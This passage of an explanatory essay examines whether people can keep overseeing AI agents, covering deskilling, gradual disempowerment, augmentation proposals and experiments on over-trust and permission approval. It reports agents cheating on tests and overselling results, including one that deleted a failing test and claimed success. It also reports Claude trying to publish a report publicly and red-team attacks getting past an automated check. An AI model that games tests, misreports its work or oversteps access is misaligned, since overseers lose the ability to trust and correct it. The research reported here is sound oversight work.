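Gray Swan wrote its scenarios to detect cheating, so the rates may not hold for everyday work. The rates are also imprecise, since Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate is 4.1% but Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to look for misconduct in real coding sessions. It found severe cases of agents overselling their success in 1.8% of sessions from a public dataset but in only 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. In one session, an agent that failed to convert a test to a new format deleted the test and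 announced that it had converted the tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of AI models' hacking skills. It counted a model as cheating if the model broke an explicit rule or went beyond what the task allowed. All five models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, so asking an agent whether it behaved well is a poor substitute for checking what it did.

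AISI describes its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cheats. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI also warns that the consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, since more capable models could find cheats that are harder to detect. The share of errors missed in the table could therefore rise even if the reviewer lost no skill.

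### From one reviewer to a whole society

The programmer's employer still needs her, if only to approve the agent's work, and so has some reason to treat her well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that much of what institutions do for people depends on this kind of need. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting. They also steer them without trying, because institutions can't run without human work and thought. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces, and they might refuse.

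If AI can do people's work, the economy and the state depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and that consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Shops sell coffee because people want it and have wages to spend on it. Without those wages, people would lose much of their influence over what the economy produces, unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

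The argument also applies to culture. Ideologies that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them, which has limited the harm they could do. If AI systems could spread such ideologies without human followers, that limit would disappear.

Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. This could weaken people's ability to use one institution to correct another, for example by voting for laws that protect jobs. None of this requires an AI to rebel or a sudden leap in AI ability. People might even grow richer for a while as their share of influence shrinks, which would make the change harder to notice.

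Lost skill could speed up the handover of work to AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, firms and individuals have less reason to invest in learning it, even before AI can do it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes handing the work to AI more attractive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a related loss of skill across whole civilisations, which he calls enfeeblement. Each generation has had to teach the next how to run the world, because otherwise nobody could have run it. If machines can run it, that reason to teach and learn disappears, and people may become unable to manage without them. Bainbridge had a similar worry, on a much smaller scale, about the next generation of plant operators.

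Still, skill and influence are separate. A highly educated population could lose its influence if nobody needed its work, and people with few skills could keep theirs if they owned the machines or had votes that counted. States already support many pensioners whose labour they don't need. This is evidence against the argument that people lose influence once their work isn't needed, but only weak evidence, because pensioners live among working people who expect to retire themselves. The labour share of US output has also stayed close to 60% for over a century, through every earlier wave of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and let people move to more complex ones, while AI may compete with them at nearly all mental work. If they are right, the labour share's past stability is little reason to expect it to last. But if some valuable work remains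 that only people can do, their influence could last much longer than the argument suggests.

### Control over one's own life

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that is far more intelligent than people and acts entirely in their interests. People must then either make their own decisions and get worse results, or follow the AI's advice and give up running their own lives. The more often they follow its advice, the less able they become to decide for themselves. Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a court puts someone's finances and life choices in the hands of a guardian.

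Krook uses self-driving cars to challenge the case for delegation. According to insurance data, Waymo's cars have 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and some people therefore ask whether humans should stop driving. Krook asks readers to imagine a car designed to prevent all harm that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party because the weather is bad.

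Much of Krook's argument depends on the stated assumption that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. Anyone who would trade some control for a 92% cut in injury claims does not share it, and most passengers would say that they are still in charge if they choose the destination. The car that won't leave is different because its owner can't overrule it. A court can end a conservatorship, and a person can stop using an adviser, but someone who has forgotten how to drive, or never learned, has to stay at home if the car won't leave. Lost skill therefore matters even on a less strict view of autonomy than Krook's, because it can make a reversible choice irreversible.

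### Objections

People have lost many skills to machines without being worse off. A person who can't do long division loses little by trusting a calculator, because the error rate in the formula is close to zero and it hardly matters how many errors she would miss. The same will be true wherever AI becomes as reliable as a calculator. Elsewhere, it matters whether people need the lost skill to catch the machine's errors. Kulveit and colleagues note that someone with a calculator still has to understand which calculation to do, and that this understanding also helps her notice an absurd result. AI systems can increasingly choose the calculation as well.

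People may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, whereas with an agent they must authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also cite users who report struggling to stay attentive, and doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. These reports are weak evidence, since people who complain about a new tool may get used to it later. A better reply is that people adapt by learning from their mistakes, and the rusty reviewer in the table hears about only two errors in twenty unless the others cause trouble that she can trace back to the agent.

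Better tools might make up for what she has lost. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they doubt that explanations and activity logs are enough, because reading them takes the same attention and judgment that she is losing. A wrong explanation may also persuade her. Automated tests are more promising because they work as well when she is tired. But they cover only what someone thought to test, and as Bainbridge pointed out about alarms, somebody has to notice when they stop working.

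Finally, developers might align AI so well with what people want that nobody needs to oversee it. Gray Swan's results are somewhat encouraging. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in only 4.1%. If those rates held in ordinary work, a reviewer who used to miss 20% of cheats would have to miss about 69% to cancel the improvement. Mitchell and colleagues object that nobody has shown that alignment can remove the need for oversight. They add that an agent flexible enough to serve many users will sometimes fail because those users need conflicting things. If developers align models by training them on users' approval, careless approvals will distort the alignment that is supposed to make checking unnecessary.

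If alignment did become that reliable, the argument about undetected errors would be much weaker, because there would be few errors to detect. The arguments about society would still apply. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions is not enough, because a company or state could use obedient systems to replace the people it once depended on. Krook argues that a perfectly aligned AI would make the problem harder, because people would have no practical reason to overrule it.

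## The proposal to augment people instead

People who stop doing a task gradually lose the ability to supervise it. An obvious remedy is for them to keep doing part of it. Researchers suggested this decades before anyone could hand a task to an AI agent, but have never agreed on which part people should keep.

### Licklider and Engelbart

In 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time preparing to think, which meant finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours converting six sets of results to a common measure, then saw what he needed to know within seconds.

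Licklider wanted computers to take over this preparation. People would still set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle situations the program didn't cover, which were individually very unlikely but together too common to ignore. Bainbridge later explained why people are poorly suited to this job if they otherwise only watch the computer. Licklider's users would be in better practice because they would spend the day working on the same problem as the computer. He contrasted his proposal with systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate fully, where people did the leftover work and were there "more to help than to be helped".

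Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most things. He allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he said the 15 might be 10 or 500. His argument for working with computers therefore applies only while people still have something to contribute.

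In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) imagined an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect chooses the layout and thinks to check whether glare from the windows could blind drivers. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect keeps what Engelbart called "executive capability", which includes planning the work, selecting the next step and supervising it. A present-day agent does most of the planning and selecting and leaves the supervising to the user.

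Engelbart saw a person's tools, language, methods and training as parts of one system, and he wanted to amplify the intelligence of that system rather than of the person alone. An architect who could design nothing without the clerk might therefore still count as a success. But Engelbart also wanted people to understand their problems better, so approving a finished design without following it would not be enough.

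### Cyborgism

The 2023 post *Cyborgism*, by NicholasKees and janus, applies the idea to language models. They wanted to speed up research on AI alignment without also speeding up the development of dangerous agents. OpenAI was planning to hand more and more of this research to AI systems, with people mostly overseeing them. NicholasKees and janus objected that making a language model a better research assistant also brings it closer to being an autonomous agent.

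Cyborgism uses a base model, which is a model trained only to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a vast collection of text. The post describes base models as having no goals of their own. If a document begins as a detective story, the model continues it as one. If the document contains a wrong answer, the model becomes more likely to add further wrong answers, because they fit what came before. Developers usually then train the base model to answer questions and follow instructions, which makes it more goal-directed and its answers less varied.

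A base model makes a poor assistant because it wanders off the subject, loses track of long documents and produces work of very uneven quality. In cyborgism, the human supplies the goal and the long-term direction, and these faults become useful. A model that wanders can follow any line of thought, and one that keeps no memory of earlier attempts can approach a problem afresh. Uneven quality matters little when the human plans to keep only the best of fifty attempts.

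The post's main example of a suitable tool is Loom, which janus built. Loom shows several continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The user follows one, prunes those that go wrong, and can return to any earlier point to generate new ones. janus generates from a handful to more than a hundred continuations, picks one, and usually branches again within a paragraph. The largest tree is about 10,000 pages long. janus writes very little of the text and steers mainly by choosing, which gives more control than it might seem to. A user who picks one of five continuations at each of 20 points selects one of 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible paths after reading 100 short passages.

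The central condition is that "the human is the only one steering". No other goals should direct the work, so it isn't enough for the human to be the more powerful partner. The post contrasts this with handing all agency to a genie, which then goes off to grant the wish. An agent that repairs the refund code overnight is much closer to the genie, because the programmer states the goal and the agent settles the details according to whatever preferences it acquired in training.

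janus also argues that people who work this closely with a model make the best overseers, because they learn how it normally behaves and notice when it does something odd. This would reverse the decline that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which overseeing an agent makes people worse at it. The evidence is janus's own experience, though, and janus had chosen to spend hours a day on this.

### Where cyborgism could fail

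NicholasKees and janus name three ways the plan could fail. One is that it might not help enough. Most of the evidence is anecdotal, and janus admits that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was too weak to help much directly with alignment research, although using it taught janus a great deal about language models.

Work on augmenting people might also turn into building agents, as with the missile that ends up steering itself. For example, Loom's record of which branches people choose would be good training data for an agent.

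The third danger, which they consider the weakest point of the plan, is that researchers trying to make AI more powerful would use the same tools. Avoiding public demonstrations or restricting access might help, but the better the tools worked, the harder it would be to keep them from spreading.

Commenters on *Cyborgism* raised the more basic problem that nobody knows how to tell whether the person is still in control. Suppose a researcher opens Loom to write about deception and forty choices later is writing about something else. The record of her choices would not show whether she had a better idea or followed the model's most vivid passages.

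Another commenter, who supported the project, pointed out that the model also steers, because it determines which five continuations the user can pick from. If a valuable idea has a 1% chance of appearing in each continuation, a user who reads five has about a 5% chance of seeing it, and one who reads a hundred has about a 63% chance. If the model never produces the idea, she has to write it herself. The condition that only the human steers is therefore never strictly met, and the model steers more when she reads and writes less.

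Reading more slows the human down, so one objection is that the human becomes the bottleneck. One commenter applied Amdahl's law and expected cyborgism to speed up research by less than 50%. That would be the limit for even the fastest model if the human's part took two-thirds of the original time. Another commenter replied that people should stay involved for as long as they can, even if agents working alone eventually do better. A research group that follows this advice has to accept falling behind groups that let agents work alone.

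### Now that the leading models are agents

In 2023, anyone who refused to use agents gave up little, because language models were bad at working alone. Today developers train the leading models to carry out long tasks, and in METR's tests the best public ones complete some that would take a skilled person more than a day. Refusing to use agents now means giving up much more. One of the main reasons to refuse was to delay dangerous agents, but refusing now does less to delay them because companies are building agents anyway.

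Loom's tree of branches would still work with a trained agent, but less well. If the model gives much the same answer every time, the user has less to choose from. Training has also made the model pursue goals such as finishing the task or winning the user's approval, so the user is no longer the only one steering.

A weaker version of the proposal may still work. An agent could offer the programmer three plans for the refund repair, each with a different rule for discounted orders, and wait for her to choose. She would make the important decisions and leave the rest to the agent, which is closer to Licklider's division of work than to cyborgism. This is difficult because the agent has to recognise which decisions she would consider important.

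### The economic case

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) shares the fear of Kulveit and colleagues that people will lose influence once nobody needs their work, and proposes augmentation as a way to prevent this. AI designed to imitate people makes them easier to replace, while AI that lets them do new things keeps them indispensable. The wealth from a fully automated economy could still be shared, but people who contributed nothing to production would have little bargaining power if the owners of the machines decided to stop sharing it.

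Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more value. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their jobs, they would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but no modern medicine. Most of the gains since then have come from new goods and services, and about 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Technology that makes workers more productive can also increase the demand for them. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour, and so many more people flew that airlines needed more pilots.

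This history is a weaker guide if AI can also invent and produce the new goods. The Greeks in Brynjolfsson's example are poor because their machines do only jobs that already exist, and he acknowledges that past performance doesn't guarantee future results.

Brynjolfsson thinks decision-makers favour automation too much. Technologists find existing human skills convenient targets because they know those skills are possible. Managers can replace a worker on one task and measure the saving without reorganising the business. The US tax system adds to this bias by taxing labour more heavily than equipment. Persuading users to stay involved with their tools would not change these incentives.

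Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, also blame misaligned incentives, along with an ideology that favours automation. But they are more cautious about augmentation. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They divide technological change into five kinds. It can make labour more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, narrow the gap between experts and novices, or create new tasks. They consider only the creation of new tasks unambiguously good for workers.

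An AI tool that makes programmers more productive can eliminate jobs or create them, depending on how much more work employers want done. Suppose a company needs 100 bug fixes a month and a programmer can do 50, so it employs two programmers. If AI lets each of them do 100, the company needs only one. But if fixes become so cheap that the company wants 300 a month, it needs three.

The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, complains that the paper leaves the meaning of "pro-worker AI" unclear. The definition is hard to apply in advance because it depends on effects that appear only after firms adopt the technology. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the think tank AEI, doubts that governments could steer those effects, since they result from millions of decisions by businesses. This is a stronger objection to choosing which AI products to support than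 to changing general incentives. Tax reform, one of the nine policy directions Acemoglu and colleagues consider, wouldn't require officials to judge individual products.

Economists may call a worker augmented when AI makes her more valuable to her employer, whether or not she controls the AI's work. A programmer whose agent doubles her value to the company would qualify even if she approved all its work without reading it. But she would probably soon lose her bargaining power, because the company could pay someone else less to approve the work.

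### AI as part of the self

Licklider and the cyborgists both separate the person who directs the work from the machine that helps. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues that this separation is breaking down because AI increasingly influences what people notice and which options they consider before they start to deliberate. People therefore can't simply judge its output from outside. The paper proposes that designers treat the person and the AI as a single thinking system in which each regulates the other. The person still sets the goals and makes the value judgments, but neither fully controls the conclusions they reach. Cyborgism tries to rule out this kind of mutual influence.

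The paper doesn't regard every lost skill as a problem, since people have always reorganised their thinking around tools such as writing. It attributes the harmful losses to "unstructured delegation", in which AI takes over evaluating information and people develop no new habits to replace it. Someone using a search engine has to compare sources, whereas a chatbot searches, compares and summarises in one step. The paper recommends that AI systems justify their answers, show their sources and uncertainty, and prompt users to check when the stakes are high. In the refund example, the agent would show the programmer which rule it had followed and warn her that it was unsure about discounted orders.

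This may not be enough for agents. Gutoreva and colleagues themselves argue that the levels of automation in Parasuraman's model are based on the assumption that good design lets people recover control, and that agents undermine this assumption by changing how people think over a long task. People whose judgment has changed in this way may not use sources and warnings well either. The paper acknowledges that nobody has directly validated its framework and that its claims, which mostly concern chatbots, may not apply to agents.

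The framework would also be hard to test. One measure the paper suggests is the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's, meaning how much knowing one helps to predict the other. It would be just as high if the programmer approved all of the agent's decisions as if the agent faithfully carried out hers, so it can't show which of them is in control. The record of choices in Loom had the same problem.

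### The objection that augmentation deskills

AI help can make people worse at their jobs even if they officially stay in charge. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues therefore argue in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) that augmentation is not inherently safe. They asked the language model GPT-4o mini for up to five ways that using an AI agent could go wrong in each of 2,078 computer-based tasks from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. The model also rated the severity of each scenario and labelled it as augmentation if the agent supported the worker or automation if it replaced them. This produced 8,356 scenarios.

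In 1,420 of these scenarios, or 17.0%, workers lose their ability to make decisions and oversee the agent because they stop questioning or checking what it produces. The 1,420 belong to a broader category of 1,782 scenarios about lost abilities, 97% of which the model labelled as augmentation. It rated most of them as limited in severity, which fits a slow decline better than a sudden disaster. The automation scenarios more often involved harm to the organisation, such as financial losses and failed operations.

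The 17.0% is a share of the scenarios that a language model wrote, so it doesn't measure how many workers stop checking. For the programmer's job, the model might describe her neglecting to read the agent's code and, separately, the agent deleting the customer database. Each counts as one scenario, even if the neglect happens every day and the deletion once in ten years. The researchers also influenced the mix by instructing the model to consider how workers interact with agents. The model produced no scenarios about geopolitical and security risks, so the researchers had to build that category from real incidents. La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading the shares as estimates of how often these problems occur.

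The 97% doesn't show that augmentation is worse for skills than automation either. If an agent replaces the worker completely, nobody is left to check it carelessly, so carelessness will almost always appear under augmentation. The model may have recorded the harm from full automation as a lost job instead of a lost skill.

To test whether the scenarios were realistic, the researchers asked 45 workers in ten occupations to rate some from their own jobs. The workers gave them an average plausibility rating of 4.03 out of 5. People in the same occupation rated the same ten scenarios, so together they covered about 100 of the 8,356. A second AI model gave the whole set 4.81. These ratings support the claim that augmentation could erode skill and oversight, but plausible events can still be rare.

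The paper exposes a weakness in the case for augmentation. It counts as augmentation any arrangement in which an agent supports a worker, even one where she approves everything without reading it. A defender could reply that this isn't augmentation, because the worker has handed over control. But if every failure is excluded this way, augmentation succeeds by definition. Its supporters need to say in advance which arrangements should keep people in charge, and then test whether those arrangements do.

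### What "framing" AI as augmentation could mean

Developers and employers could present AI as a way to augment people by changing what they tell users, how the interface divides work between the user and the AI, or which objective they train the model on.

The easiest option is to change what users are told. An employer can remind the programmer that she is responsible for the code and that the agent is only helping. But checking a repair still takes her two minutes, so the reminder will work only if it makes her care more about the errors she might miss. The words developers use among themselves may matter too. *Cyborgism* points out that people often make AI the subject of the sentence when they describe future research, as when OpenAI wrote that AI systems could "take over more and more of our alignment work". Someone who describes the goal this way may never think of building a tool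 like Loom.

The interface determines which decisions reach the user. Loom's users work mainly by choosing between branches. An agent could similarly require the programmer to choose a plan or write down how refunds on discounted orders should work before it starts. She would then have a decision to make whether or not anyone had told her she was in charge. But she could still pick the first plan every time, or switch to a product that requires less input.

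Training affects what the model does when neither the user nor the interface has specified it. If developers reward the model only for finishing tasks quickly, it will tend to guess at the discount rule because asking takes time. They could instead reward it for raising the decisions that users later say they wanted to make, or for leaving users able to explain the finished work. These results are harder to measure, because a developer can count finished tasks immediately but might have to wait months to find out whether users have lost skill.

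A company can change one of these without the others. It can sell an agent as a "copilot" and let it work for six hours without asking a question, or train a model to consult people and then sell it with the questions turned off. Evidence about one change may therefore not apply to the others. Even if reminding programmers of their responsibility didn't make them check more carefully, an interface that made them choose the plan might.

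## Experiments on whether people check AI output

People stay in charge of an AI system only if they notice when it is wrong, however a company presents it. Researchers can test whether people notice by planting an error in the AI's output and counting how many catch it. Experiments published in 2026 did this with logic puzzles, film trivia and a coding agent's requests for permission.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

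The Cognitive Reflection Test is a set of questions with tempting wrong answers that can be ruled out with a little arithmetic. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reworded puzzles of this kind. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total and preregistered them, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In the first, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) beside each puzzle that they could use if they wanted to. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest,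 with a short explanation in both cases. The chatbot behaved normally on any other subject.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

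Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender. The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot caused a mistake, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway. Someone who thinks the ball costs 10 cents, asks the chatbot and reads "10 cents" has followed bad advice but would have been wrong without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot made a difference only on puzzles where people opened it, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points.

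The answers also don't show how much participants thought. A participant who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like one who copied the answer without reading the puzzle.

Even with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, people solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than without one. On these figures, a chatbot helps as long as it is right more than about 36% of the time, although people might consult a less accurate one less often. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave agrees that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it".

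People with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Roughly half of that rise matched a real improvement in their scores. But participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident than the others, so they seem not to have noticed that their advice was worse.

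### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, all 485 participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which came at a random point. About half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

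Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles it got right, far more than people solved alone with unlimited time. They solved only 12.1% of the puzzles it got wrong.

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants were given a reason to check the chatbot's answers. They earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each puzzle they answered correctly, and learned after each one whether they had got it right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. The table shows the share of puzzles each group solved.

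| Group | No AI | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The bonus and feedback improved every score, but they improved the score without AI most. A faulty chatbot therefore lowered the motivated group's score by about 19 points compared with working alone, and the other group's by about 12. The scores without AI come from a single puzzle per person, so the difference between 12 and 19 may be due to chance, but there is no sign that motivation reduced the damage. Overall, the motivated group did about as well with the chatbot (63.3%) as without it. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) quotes Nave as saying that a good AI system helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong. The bonus and feedback together did not prevent the harm from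 wrong answers.

Because Shaw and Nave always combined the two, we can't tell from their experiment which one made people more careful. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied feedback separately. In the first of their four experiments, 123 students each discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

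In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student's original answer. It persuaded 95% of the students it had always advised correctly, 80% of those it had advised correctly half the time, and 61% of those it had always misled. So the students learned from its record, but most of those it had misled four times in a row still believed it, partly because they had been very unsure about the fifth question. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance.

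Without feedback, people did not learn which models to trust. Across the experiments, people who received feedback accepted advice from consistently helpful models 67% of the time and from consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. These models were instructed to be as persuasive as possible, even by saying false things, so people might more easily notice mistakes from an ordinary assistant that is not instructed to mislead them.

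Users rarely get such quick feedback in everyday life. Jones and colleagues point out that people tend to ask AI about things they don't already know, and that the consequences of bad advice may appear late or have several possible causes.

### Saying "I don't know"

People who can't check an answer can still decline to give one, and Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes them less willing to decline in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know.

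In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the rates were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined. The table shows how often people declined.

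| Experiment | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes explained once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Reminder with each question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Reminder, AI advice appears unasked | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes, but their results didn't support this. Stakes made people decline somewhat more often when they saw a reminder with each question, by similar amounts with and without AI. When people had to ask for the AI's advice, stakes also made them ask less often. In the experiment with reminders, the average number of questions on which they asked fell from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. Even so, under the payment rule, the average participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared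 with about 3 cents without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't delegating sensibly, because the AI was usually wrong. But participants couldn't have known that the researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong, or which answers were correct. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering is better on average than not answering if the chance of being right is above 50%. Anyone who thought the AI was usually right therefore had good reason to answer. Participants may have been just as willing as before to admit ignorance, but mistaken about how often the model was right.

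That mistake still did harm. When nothing was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI only 9.2%, so many people with AI must have abandoned answers they would have got right alone. In the experiment that measured confidence, AI raised confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale when there were no stakes. A better model would have done less harm. The more advanced models the researchers tried often answered most of the questions correctly, and nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

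### Approving an agent's commands

Someone using an agent has to judge its actions as well as its answers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before it acts. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many subscribers. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and is meant to block those that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment that compared the check with people.

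A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

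People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. This pattern fits approval fatigue. Lost skill can't explain it, because nobody loses the ability to recognise a dangerous command in one session. However, Anthropic doesn't report randomly assigning testers to see the command early or late, so those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

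The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because they were working in an artificial environment where nothing of their own was at risk. A programmer whose company could lose its customer database would presumably read more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the command was clearly dangerous. People would probably miss a subtle one more often. Each tester saw only one such command, so the experiment can't show whether people are more careful after a close call.

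Anthropic makes the automated check and benefits if users accept it, since the company advertises auto mode as a way to get more work done with fewer interruptions. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, and a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Still, the gap between people and the check is very large. Even if real developers caught dangerous commands at four times the testers' rate, they would catch only about 54%.

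### The case for automated checks

Companies often respond to worries about AI agents by promising to keep a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person approves the agent's actions. If people approve reflexively, this step may offer less protection than an automated check would. It could even do harm if a company gives an agent more dangerous work because it believes someone is watching.

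A firm could use both the check and a human, but the experiment suggests that the human would add little. The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%) instead of 937 (89.0%), and 110 would still have got through.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

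Checking actions one at a time does not reveal whether the agent is pursuing the right goal or following a sensible plan. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check could detect the danger from that step alone. But suppose an agent decides to refund the full price to customers who bought at a discount. It edits a file, runs the tests and publishes the change. Each step looks routine, so a check designed to catch destructive commands would not flag them.

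People may be better at judging plans than single actions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. They may read plans more carefully, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. An automated check could spare the programmer dozens of minor requests, leaving her more attention for the rule on discounted orders.

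Somebody also has to judge whether the check works, just as somebody has to notice when one of Bainbridge's alarms stops working. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, try to get harmful actions past the check. After Anthropic fixed weaknesses that Apollo found, the check missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. Apollo designed these attacks to defeat the check, so the check may miss a smaller share of harmful actions in ordinary use. A few specialists attacking a system will probably find more weaknesses than thousands of users trying to finish their work. But users then depend on those specialists to find the weaknesses and on the company to fix them.

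Users can't leave everything to the check, even in auto mode. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Much like Bainbridge's plant operator, the user still has to handle what the automation can't.

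### Long use of mostly reliable AI

In these experiments, either the AI was wrong far more often than a useful product would be, or the researchers planted a single obvious danger. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Shaw as calling the puzzle experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon", not a complete account of how people use AI. The experiments show that many people will accept a wrong answer that a minute's thought would have exposed, but not how often this happens in ordinary use or how much harm it does.

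Accepting an AI's answers without checking them is less harmful when the AI is more reliable. If Shaw and Nave's chatbot had been right 98% of the time and participants had followed it just as readily, they would have solved about 70% of the puzzles, compared with 46% without it. Rarely checking such a chatbot would be reasonable unless a single wrong answer could do serious harm.

People would probably check a reliable AI even less, and Jones and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence for this. After their model had advised students correctly four times in a row, its argument for a false answer persuaded 96% of them, compared with 71% of students it had advised correctly only half the time. These groups had only 24 and 21 students, all initially unsure of the answer. But the first group's experience, in which a system earned their trust and then made a mistake, is much closer to what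 users of a good AI product face.

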